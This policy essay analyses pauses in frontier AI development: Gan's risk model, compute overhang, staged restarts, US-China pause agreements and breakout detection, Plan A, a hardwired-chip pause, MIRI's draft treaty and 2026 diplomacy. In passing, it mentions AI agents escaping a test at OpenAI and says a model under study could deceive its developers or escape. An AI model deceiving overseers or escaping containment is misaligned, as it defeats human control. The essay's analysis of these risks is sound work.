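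Suppose the danger from AI progress each month rises with the square of its speed. Two months at normal speed then carry a total danger of 1 + 1 = 2. Pausing for a month and then moving at double speed for a month produces the same progress, but with a total danger of 0 + 4 = 4.

The table applies Gan's formulas to a pause at the start of takeoff in which nobody learns anything about safety. The last column replaces the proportional rule with the square, adjusted so that a full-speed takeoff without a pause still carries a 75% risk:

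| Length of wasted pause | Risk if step hazard is proportional to speed | Risk if it rises with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 6 months | 73% | 76% |
| 12 months | 70% | 78% |
| 24 months | 65% | 85% |
| 36 months | 62% | 95% |

For a one-year pause, the effect switches from helpful to harmful when the hazard rises with roughly the 1.6th power of speed. Nobody has measured how the hazard actually changes with speed. The proportional rule makes sense for flaws that a model would have however quickly a lab trained it. The steeper rule makes sense if people usually catch flaws by testing and using a model, because testers need time that extra chips can't fully replace. After a three-year pause, the second half of takeoff lasts less than a month in the scenario, and at that speed the steeper rule seems more believable.

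Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue more broadly that if people already have a dangerous technology, stopping isn't safe, because they remain exposed to it. Further development can reduce the danger by producing protective technology and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and may be high. In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) put more weight on the argument that acceleration shortens the time spent at each level of technology.

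That is a good reason to doubt that a permanent halt would be safest, but a weaker argument against a temporary pause on frontier AI, during which the rest of the economy could keep growing and safety researchers could keep working. According to the quoted passage, the safest growth rate stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger, even with the steeper relationship.

### What an interrupted pause can still achieve

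A government can't be certain that a pause will last, so before starting one, it has to consider how likely the pause is to end early and how bad that would be. This is true even if, as supporters of pausing can fairly argue, the damage would come from lifting the pause too soon.

In Gan's scenario, the answer depends mostly on what the chips do during the pause. The next table assumes that safety research works as well as Gan's main scenario supposes, and that labs return to full-speed research when the pause ends. It compares moving the research chips to safety with using all compute to serve customers. The last two columns use the steeper relationship between speed and danger:

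| Pause ends after | Research chips moved to safety | All compute serves customers | Safety, steeper hazard | Customers, steeper hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% | 75% | 60% | 76% |
| 6 months | 43% | 74% | 46% | 77% |
| 9 months | 30% | 72% | 34% | 77% |
| 12 months | 20% | 70% | 24% | 78% |

If a government plans a 12-month pause for safety research but pressure from companies ends it after six months, the risk is 43%. That is about twice the risk after the full year, but far below the 75% risk with no pause. The steeper relationship adds only a few percentage points because the safety work protects every later model.

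If the chips serve customers instead, labs end up with slightly less safety knowledge than if they had never paused. Gan assumes that labs still learn at half the usual rate during the pause by studying the models in use, so they gain about six months' worth of normal safety learning in 12 months. But the takeoff that follows lasts 11 months instead of 18, so they lose almost seven months' worth.

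These percentages depend on how productive safety research would be, which nobody has observed. Gan chose a value to match the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could lower the risk to 40%. The calculation also leaves out China. Still, it suggests that a long pause without safety work is more dangerous than a pause used for safety work that ends halfway through.

A pause that ends early could also make the next one harder to start. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. They might draw the same conclusion from a pause that ended before producing results.

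He would prefer to reach roughly human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, so that researchers could study that system instead of a weaker predecessor. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. If he is right, ending the pause after the first year would sacrifice much less safety progress than ending it in the first month.

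This seems to contradict Gan's warning about late pauses. The two differ partly because Bostrom wants to hold back the dangerous system, while Gan's state hazard covers a model that people are already using. A lab could reduce that hazard by restricting access, although a model under study inside the lab could still deceive its developers or escape. Gan's 12.8-month calculation also assumes that safety research achieves nothing. In another version of the calculation, safety research becomes three times as productive over takeoff, but half of what researchers learn early stops being useful. In that version, the best time to start a 12-month safety pause is month nine, though this lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than starting immediately.

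### Who gains from the stored compute

The compute that builds up during a unilateral pause belongs mostly to the country that paused. This is why the US still finishes takeoff first in Gan's example of a 36-month pause, even though Chinese labs take the lead after 12 months. American compute grows 64-fold during the pause, and the US finishes in month 39.6, while Chinese labs would finish in about month 48.

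Even so, China would have the most capable models for about two years. Gan acknowledges that this could matter a lot if a country can use a temporary lead before anyone finishes takeoff.

The result reverses if Chinese labs are stronger. The table uses the same formulas with the two estimates of the American compute advantage from IFP and Parrack, and assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. The dates are approximate:

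| Chinese research speed compared with American | American compute advantage this implies | China passes the paused US | China finishes takeoff | Longest pause after which the US still finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (Gan's example) | 58 to 1 | Month 12 | Month 48 | 46 months |
| 25% | 16 to 1 | Month 9 | Month 38 | 34 months |
| 53% | 3.5 to 1 | Month 7 | Month 28 | 19 months |

If the US has a 16 to 1 advantage and pauses for 36 months, China finishes takeoff slightly before the US does. The gap is small enough that American labs might still finish first by learning from China's newer models, a possibility Gan's model leaves out. If the US advantage is 3.5 to 1, China finishes while the US is still paused. Gan's example is therefore reassuring about a pause that runs a few months too long, but not about a three-year pause while China continues.

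A slow restart would also help China. In Gan's example, American labs could take almost ten months to get their training systems running again and still finish first. With a 16 to 1 advantage, they would have no such margin after a 36-month pause. They would also lose if they stopped buying chips and American compute didn't grow during the three-year pause. Even if normal growth then resumed, the US would need the full 18 months to finish takeoff and would get there in month 54, about six months after the slowest Chinese labs in the table.

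An early end can therefore be good for the US lead even when it is bad for safety. American labs that restart after six months have lost little of their lead and gained some compute. A government worried mainly about China would find that attractive, and might accept unfinished safety work in return.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack show how small most real interruptions are by comparison. According to Parrack, the pauses delayed the company by weeks or months, even counting a cancelled release. OpenAI stopped only parts of its work, so it could keep using its chips for other work, and its competitors didn't have to stop.

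In Gan's scenario, a one-month pause leaves a lab with 12% more compute and makes its research about 6% faster. If the pause came at the start of takeoff, takeoff would end about 11 days later. An overhang of that size would be hard to notice among the other things that affect a company's progress.

The pauses are more informative about what makes a company stop. When a company stops because of a specific failure, repairing it is a natural condition for restarting. But fixing the weakness that let agents escape from one test doesn't show that the next model will be safe. OpenAI's chief scientist set a standard in September that covered alignment and monitoring as a whole. By that standard, a restart after repairing one system could still be early.

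### Restarting in stages

A government could reduce the danger from stored compute by limiting how quickly labs put it back into research. In Gan's scenario, for example, labs would need only one-eighth of their compute to return to their old pace after a one-year pause. Limiting them to that share would prevent a burst of progress.

Returning to the old pace after a pause is less risky than restarting at full speed, because labs have more time for safety research during takeoff. If research chips worked on safety during a year-long pause, the chance of catastrophe is 15% at the old pace and 20% at full speed. If all compute served customers instead, the figures are 57% and 70%. Returning to the old pace also means the government doesn't have to settle whether danger rises more than proportionally with speed, because labs never move faster than they would have without the pause.

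Gan examines a stronger version in which safety research gets the spare chips as well. Labs use all their compute for safety research for a year, then put one-eighth into capability research and the rest into safety until takeoff ends. The chance of catastrophe falls to 2%, or 8% if safety research is about 30% less productive than expected. But customers get no service for 30 months, which no company would accept voluntarily and few governments would impose.

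A cheaper version starts with 7.5 months of safety research. Labs then use 21% of their compute for capability research, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at the expected productivity. Customers lose about half the value they would have received over two years, but only 4% over five years, because services return to normal after takeoff and are worth much more by then.

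A simpler rule would limit the size of training runs. The limit could start at the size of the largest run before the pause and double every six months. Auditors might find this easier to check than how each lab divides its compute. But labs also make progress through smaller experiments and better algorithms. If researchers found a way during the pause to train an equally capable model with half the compute, the limit would have to start half as high to prevent a jump in capabilities.

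Staged restarts also give up the time that stored compute would recover. For a one-year pause at the start of takeoff, that is about seven months. A country that restarts because its rival has nearly caught up will be reluctant to lose that time, so a staged restart is more realistic after a planned pause than in an emergency, unless the government sets the stages in advance and has a reason to keep to them.

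### Conditions instead of dates

A government could also avoid an early end by keeping the pause in place until labs meet certain conditions, rather than until a fixed date. For example, labs might have to show that outside testers can reliably catch a model built to deceive them.

Gan shows why a date is hard to choose. In the main scenario, regulators allow a monthly hazard of about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model alone would be 57 times the total limit. Reducing it to the limit would take about 5.8 halvings. If labs used all their compute for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17 months, or at least 34 if safety research were half as productive. Anyone setting a two-year limit on the work would not know whether it was too short or longer than necessary.

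If AI development has to meet safety conditions before it continues, the main uncertainty is how long it will take rather than how safe it will be. Gan considers a hazard limit that delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as expected, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Under a rule that instead fixes how labs divide their compute, the dates stay the same and the danger depends on how productive the research is.

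Bostrom also favours responding to evidence. In one of his models, researchers test an AI system each time their work has reduced its risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. Decision-makers launch it sooner if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which gives better results on average than choosing a launch date without tests. But the tests are crude, because a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each one 80% of the time, and a system with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time. A few passes can rule out a very dangerous system without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

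Someone also has to act on the results. Companies could pressure the testers to approve a model, and a government could change the conditions when they became inconvenient. The conditions would be harder to weaken quietly if officials published them before the pause and had to explain each change, though a legislature could still repeal them.

### A pause that never ends

Some people worry more that a pause will never end. Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without admitting that it was permanent. This is more likely if nobody can meet the conditions for ending the pause. For example, a law that requires proof that a superintelligence is safe might never allow anyone to build one.

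Bostrom thinks many people would die as a result. He estimates that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400. If the only choice were to launch it immediately or never, launching would increase their average remaining lifespan as long as the chance of it killing everybody was below about 97%. When he allows for waiting while AI becomes safer, the best delay is months or a few years in many versions of his model, and much longer in some. Never launching can be best if the danger is extreme and safety research barely reduces it.

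The 97% figure counts only people now alive, assumes that success would extend life enormously, and treats everyone's years as interchangeable. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and counting them makes waiting much easier to justify. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that, on that view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he left this consideration for future work. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading fits Bostrom's advice to reach advanced AI quickly better than his advice to pause before deploying it.

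Both outcomes have some precedent. Guidelines replaced the ban on recombinant DNA experiments after about a year, but the safety rules that made American reactors more expensive have lasted for decades. AI companies would have a strong financial interest in ending a pause, which makes a permanent one less likely, though a public frightened by a serious accident might resist them.

An indefinite pause might also be impossible to maintain. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which hardware and algorithms improve until somebody can run a dangerous model on consumer equipment. Governments could not easily control such a model. The pause would end without anyone deciding to restart, possibly before the safety work was done.

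Combining restart conditions with regular votes could guard against both a pause that ends too early and one that never ends. Labs could restart when they met the conditions, and the pause would expire after, say, 18 months unless Congress voted to extend it. Before each vote, independent assessors would report on what safety researchers had learned and how close China was to catching up. Requiring a vote would prevent the pause from continuing through neglect, but companies could concentrate their lobbying on that date. A staged restart would matter most if they defeated an extension, because it would limit how much research they could do with the chips they had stored.

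## Pauses agreed by both countries, and how growing compute weakens them

If China pauses too, the gap between the two countries' best models stays the same, and both can spend the time on safety research. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month American pause used for safety research lowers it to 29%, and a mutual pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. But China catches up with a paused US after 12 months in this example, while a mutual pause can last longer without changing the gap. A two-year mutual pause lowers the risk to 7%, and a three-year one to 2.3%.

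These figures assume that both countries keep their word and that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from both. Without the second assumption, a two-year mutual pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 79%.

A mutual pause therefore answers the objection about China in principle, but each country has to worry about a breakout, in which the other secretly returns to capability research. That worry grows during the pause because both countries keep installing chips.

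### The agreement game

Gan treats the agreement as a game in which a leader and a follower, here standing for the US and China, can each pause or advance. Each country gets 1 for surviving and a further 4 for controlling advanced AI, but they split the 4 equally if both pause or both advance. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

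A mutual pause is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. The same arithmetic gives a country these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone can't solve it.

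Inspections can deter cheating. In Gan's game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, each country pays its share of the cost and then decides whether to comply or secretly advance. A country that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 unless inspectors catch it within the response window. If they do, the other country restarts and both end up in a race worth 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because a country that kept waiting while its rival advanced would get only 0.6.

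The monitoring has to pass two tests. It must be strong enough to deter cheating, and it mustn't cost either country more than the agreement is worth. Write *C* for the value of a mutual pause, *B* for a successful breakout and *R* for a race. If inspectors find a breakout at an average rate of *m* per month, the response window is *w* months, and each country pays *η* per unit of monitoring, the agreement can hold when

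ln((*B* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)) / *w* ≤ *m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / *η*.

With Gan's numbers, complying beats cheating if inspectors have at least a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so inspectors have that long to catch a breakout, which requires a detection rate of about 3.2% a month. Gan sets *η* at 27, so the highest rate either country would accept is 5.6% a month. The required rate is below that maximum, so the agreement can work.

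The agreement can also fail, because both countries still race if each expects the other to cheat. And a 32% chance of catching a breakout before it succeeds is low for a treaty about something this dangerous, since a country that tried one would succeed 68% of the time. The countries in Gan's model accept this because each knows the other has no reason to try. A real government might not trust that calculation. To keep the chance of a successful breakout below 10%, it would need a detection rate of about 19% a month, which would cost more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

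### Why time works against the agreement

During the pause, neither country's models improve, but compute keeps doubling every six months in Gan's scenario. A secret research programme that starts later therefore has more chips from its first day. It reaches the leader's frozen frontier sooner, even though the distance hasn't changed:

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Detection rate needed per month | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
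|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7% | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | 0.70 |

Each country's payoff from a race is 1.0, so by month 24 both would prefer racing to an agreement with enough inspection. The two limits on monitoring meet at month 18.9, when the response window has shrunk to 6.9 months. Gan concludes that agreements are time-limited.

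Negotiators could easily miss this if they watched only the gap between the two countries' models. They might also write a detection standard that stops working in the second year. For example, a treaty might require inspectors to find any breakout within ten months. That is quick enough on the first day, but a country that starts cheating after a year needs only 8.6 months, so inspectors could meet the standard and still be too late. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time, or an earlier restart date.

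The same model implies that after a four-year pause in both countries, the follower would catch up in about two months. By then, inspectors would have to work almost continuously, and the other country would need to be ready to restart at short notice.

### What moves the date

Gan varies the inputs one at a time. The last column shows how long the agreement can hold:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
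|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed, up from 13% | 8.0 |
| The follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed | 2.5 |
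| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never |
| The leader expects 60% of the control in a race | 2.9 |

With cheaper monitoring, the agreement in the three-year example lasts until month 31.8, because a breakout started after that could not succeed before the pause ends on schedule.

In this example, a two-month delay in responding shortens the agreement by eight months. Relearning how to run large training jobs after a pause could take months. A country could reduce the delay by keeping a team and a data centre ready to restart, but its rival might mistake those preparations for a breakout.

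Matched safety research makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by ending it. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe with a three-year mutual pause falls by about a third if Chinese labs do as much safety work as American ones. Gan applies the same reduction to the 10% risk in the game, which gives the extra six and a half months. Inspectors would also have to check the safety work, but this would cancel the extra time only if it raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

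The compute rows are less encouraging, because Gan's follower has only about 1.7% of the leader's compute, and the ratios from IFP and Parrack both give China a larger share. With IFP's ratio of 16 to 1, the agreement would hold until around month nine. With Parrack's 3.5 to 1, China could already catch up in about 6.9 months on the first day of the pause, leaving hardly any room for an agreement unless monitoring gets cheaper.

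Chip exports therefore affect a mutual pause as well as a unilateral one. Selling China more chips might improve relations but would also shorten the time the US has to respond to a breakout. China has a similar problem with a secret American programme. Gan's main example fixes China's response window at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and an American breakout becomes decisive after as much progress as a full-speed takeoff makes in its first 12 months, the date moves forward to month 12.4.

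### How much rests on assumptions

Gan derives the fall in catch-up time from the takeoff model but chooses the values in the game. The value of 4 for control isn't based on evidence, and the monitoring cost of 27 is an assumed input. Halving that cost makes the agreement last more than a year longer, and doubling it rules out any agreement, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

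The game also differs from the rest of Gan's work in its risks, with a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race compared with 80% in the takeoff model. With the takeoff model's risks, the agreement can hold only between about month six and month ten. Before month six, a race would be so dangerous that the US would rather let China advance than restart, and China would know it. Safety research during those six months makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to restart becomes believable. If a full-speed takeoff is much safer than Gan assumes, with a 25% risk from American AI, a mutual pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once.

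Gan also counts the leader as beaten once the follower passes the leader's frozen frontier, even though the US would still finish takeoff first in this example. This definition is reasonable only if a country could use a brief lead to do something irreversible.

The direction of the effect is more convincing than the date, because in every version Gan tries, any window that exists at the start is shorter after two years. But this assumes the cheating country can use a growing supply of chips, which treaty designers can try to prevent. The game also covers only one round of decisions, whereas countries that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by cheating once.

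### Finding a breakout

Inspectors could track chips more easily than ideas. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised a podcast interview on verification for 80,000 Hours with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. According to their summary, about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. These estimates don't account for the secrets a country might lose by letting inspectors in.

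The summary adds that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That is true while the open projects are advancing, but during a full pause even a slow covert project would gain on them. If one country controlled the undeclared 1% and put all of it into research, it would have slightly more research compute than Gan assumes for China. Much of that 1% is probably scattered among universities and small companies and would be hard to assemble, but inspectors still couldn't ignore it.

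Tracking new chips would help more than its share of a treaty's budget might suggest. If every chip made after the pause began went to a known and inspected building, a secret project would have only the chips its country had hidden beforehand, so its compute wouldn't grow and the response window would stop shrinking. A country could still divert chips from declared data centres, but inspectors on site would have a good chance of noticing.

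The inspectors would then need to distinguish training from serving customers, which is harder now that so much training is reinforcement learning. Governments would also have to judge whether a violation mattered and have a response ready in time. Gan cites an American assessment of the START nuclear treaties that separated these tasks from collecting information. A government that spent four months arguing over an ambiguous report from a data centre would use up more than half of a 6.9-month window.

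### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in the summer of 2026, proposes letting compute grow but making the growth reversible. In the scenario, the US and China make a deal in 2029, halt frontier progress in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The group calls this a recommendation rather than a prediction.

According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the deal begins when each country declares its compute and new training runs stop temporarily worldwide. Training then resumes under what the plan calls total research transparency, with companies publishing their algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with their governments and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell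 chips, and data centres would have to be very secure against cyberattack. Eventually, the chips would carry software that let either the US or China stop them at any time.

That last rule deals with the overhang. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that if a deal collapsed after years of chip production, the countries would resume racing with ten or even 100 times as much compute as before. By the square-root rule, their research would be about three to ten times as fast. He wants a collapse to return both countries to roughly where they were before the deal, so each must be able to disable or destroy the data centres the other built during the deal. Building new data centres in places the rival can reach would serve the same purpose. The plan's name for this arrangement is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", according to hardlyworking1.

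In Gan's terms, a country that caught its rival cheating could disable the chips that made a late breakout so quick, as well as race to catch up. This works only if the switches still function when relations are at their worst, and a country preparing a breakout would first try to remove them from its own chips. Inspectors could, however, look for physical signs of that removal.

The plan's main weakness is that researchers would still know about better algorithms after data centres were destroyed. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. The plan's transparency rule would then make that method available to everyone. Another commenter replied that this overstates the problem, since Plan A includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress. One of the plan's authors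 was open to restricting what researchers may tell each other if there were enough political support, but thought such limits would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI systems were safe.

The reply is partly right, because secrecy does harm safety. But by its own account, the plan can restore the old balance of chips without restoring the old level of knowledge. Another participant in the discussion preferred to severely restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. That would leave far fewer chips available if the deal failed.

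Plan A also calls for other countries and companies to catch up with the frontier, so that no small group controls it. In Gan's model, however, this makes a pause harder to keep. If two countries are equal, whichever one breaks the agreement takes the lead immediately, so an agreement can work only if a short lead isn't decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the agreement holds until month 12.4. If it takes only six, no agreement is possible at Gan's monitoring cost.

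These dates don't directly apply to Plan A, because Gan's pause begins at the start of the takeoff period and Plan A's begins at the end. Models that match top experts would probably make a breakout even faster. They might also make inspections cheaper, if the countries trusted AI to help with them.

Other critics think the plan is weakest on politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor every chip but includes no procedures for making decisions. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he imagines ongoing coordination rather than a treaty that officials sign before going home. He compares the arrangement to the Allies in the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. The comparison describes how officials would communicate, but not who would decide whether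 a model was safe enough to continue.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He reports that individual authors give the scenario's Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that their analysis puts the chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years at about 48%. If that risk were the same every year, a five-year pause would have a 28% chance of breaking down. The 80,000 Hours summary gives a slightly higher 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen, but defends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

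He no longer thinks the US has to wait for a deal before acting. He now thinks it should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, partly because he expects slower American progress to slow Chinese labs too.

### The hardwired pause

Another way to stop compute from piling up is to make chips that can't train new models. A group of researchers proposed this in an October 2026 report on a "hardwired pause", and three of them, all professors at the University of California, Berkeley, summarised it in Mint.

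Chip factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that run approved models quickly, in some cases with a model's design and weights built into the circuits. As production grew, countries would phase out their older chips. Customers would get more AI service each year while the supply of training compute shrank. According to the paper, such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

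Chips like these already exist, but few companies want hardware that can run only one model when a better one comes out every few months. A pause would remove that drawback. Switching to these chips would also address the growth in training compute that makes ordinary pauses harder to keep, because a country that broke the agreement after five years might have less training compute than it had at the start. In Gan's model, the response window could then grow over time instead of shrinking.

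The professors argue that governments could enforce an agreed pause because so few companies can make advanced chips. Each of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML itself depends on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Anyone breaking the agreement to train a model well beyond OpenAI's Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince everyone that the chips were being used for something else, such as serving paying customers.

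The main weakness is the existing stock of chips. These would remain the best training hardware in the world for years, until factories had made enough replacements, and the response window would not lengthen until then. The professors accept that a pause might fail without a thorough count of these chips, and that better training methods would make cheating easier to hide. But they argue that countries deal with each other repeatedly, so a government tempted to cheat has to weigh a quick gain against everything it would lose if the agreement collapsed. Good monitoring makes the gain less likely. They cite the containment of nuclear weapons as a reason to try.

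That reply is weakest in the most pessimistic case of Gan's game, where a successful breakout gives a country permanent superiority, because there would be no later rounds in which the other country could punish it. The reply works better if a breakout would bring only a temporary lead.

The design also has practical problems. If testers found a dangerous flaw in an approved model, a company couldn't retrain it if its weights were built into the chip, and would have to replace the hardware or filter the model's output. Chips that only run a model can also generate training data for a smaller number of hidden training chips. And since chipmakers would still know how to make training chips, a country that controlled its own factories could eventually go back to producing them. The professors would allow some training chips in internationally governed research centres, where scientists would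 have to declare what they were doing.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The strictest of the three proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long argued against building superintelligence with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a complete draft treaty with no end date. Its restrictions would stay until the danger had passed, possibly for decades, and the conditions for lifting them might include an AI safety field with years of proven success.

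The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²². The upper limit is low enough to stop companies from training new models on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about four times as many calculations, though they could keep using existing models like it.

Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, satellite images and other open sources, informants and surprise inspections. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s would take two to four years to reach the upper limit, but only a week or two to reach the lower one. The rule would therefore prevent large secret runs better than it would enforce the approval requirement.

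The treaty also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty impossible to verify. This is its most controversial part, but without it, research could undermine the treaty's compute limits by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls threefold a year. The upper limit is 100 times the lower one, so at that rate a run at the lower limit could match one at the upper limit after just over four years. At the 16-fold annual rate in MIRI's other work, it would take about 20 months. Inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually for home computers.

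Verifying a research ban would require monitoring the people able to do the research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. This is feasible for people at well-known labs but less so for a secret government team, which a rival would worry about most.

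The treaty's main weakness, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge, is that it doesn't require existing chips to be destroyed. A country that left the agreement could quickly put them back into use, leaving others little time to stop it. If governments destroyed the chips and closed the chip factories, a country might need ten years or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. They are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the treaty would be enough to stop a rogue state.

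The answer is plausible for a small country that depends on imported chips. It is much weaker for the US or China, because sanctions and export controls wouldn't stop either of them quickly. The draft treaty allows countries to go beyond sanctions to disrupt a project, but using force against a nuclear power could start the kind of war the treaty should help prevent. Between the two leading countries, the treaty relies on each being able to restart before the other gets far ahead, so it has the same time limit as Gan's agreement. Tracking new chips would give them more time if one broke out secretly, but not if it openly took control of its own data centres.

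Scher and colleagues are right that an agreement between the US and China alone wouldn't last indefinitely. They estimate that the next country would reach the present frontier in a couple of years. They expect most other countries to join once the US and China have agreed, and would use sanctions against those that refused.

They also admit that neither government is worried enough to sign, so their draft starts with small steps that build trust, such as sharing information, and adds restrictions as support grows. They warn against waiting too long, because chips will spread, governments may build secret data centres, and once AI can do research, a treaty would have to restrict how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones.

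### Where the US and China stand

The two governments have begun talks about AI, but not about a pause. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the dialogue the "AI Dialogue", as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". Both governments promised another exchange in November.

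Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal with accidents. Paul Triolo suggested that it could be used if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Chris McGuire thought that September's modest results might be about as much as relations currently allow, because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up.

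On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a slightly wider agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would help prepare for a pause, since a treaty freezing capability would need tests both countries accepted. But Bessent also said the countries would keep competing and should have no illusions about their differences.

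Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. Xinhua, China's state news agency, said Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both accounts. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but that claim needs better support than one financial news site. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November.

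The agreement on military decisions could reduce the risk of accidental war, but it doesn't limit how capable either country's models become. On the day he met Xi, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and wouldn't let anything stifle it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation, but mostly on sharing AI, including open models for developing countries, which is compatible with a pause but isn't a step towards one.

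The two countries also still disagree over chips. The tighter American rules on renting chips took effect on the day of the summit, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction over them. In Gan's model, limiting China's compute in this way would help a future pause last longer. But China may be less willing to open its data centres to a country trying to keep chips out of them. The two leaders expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
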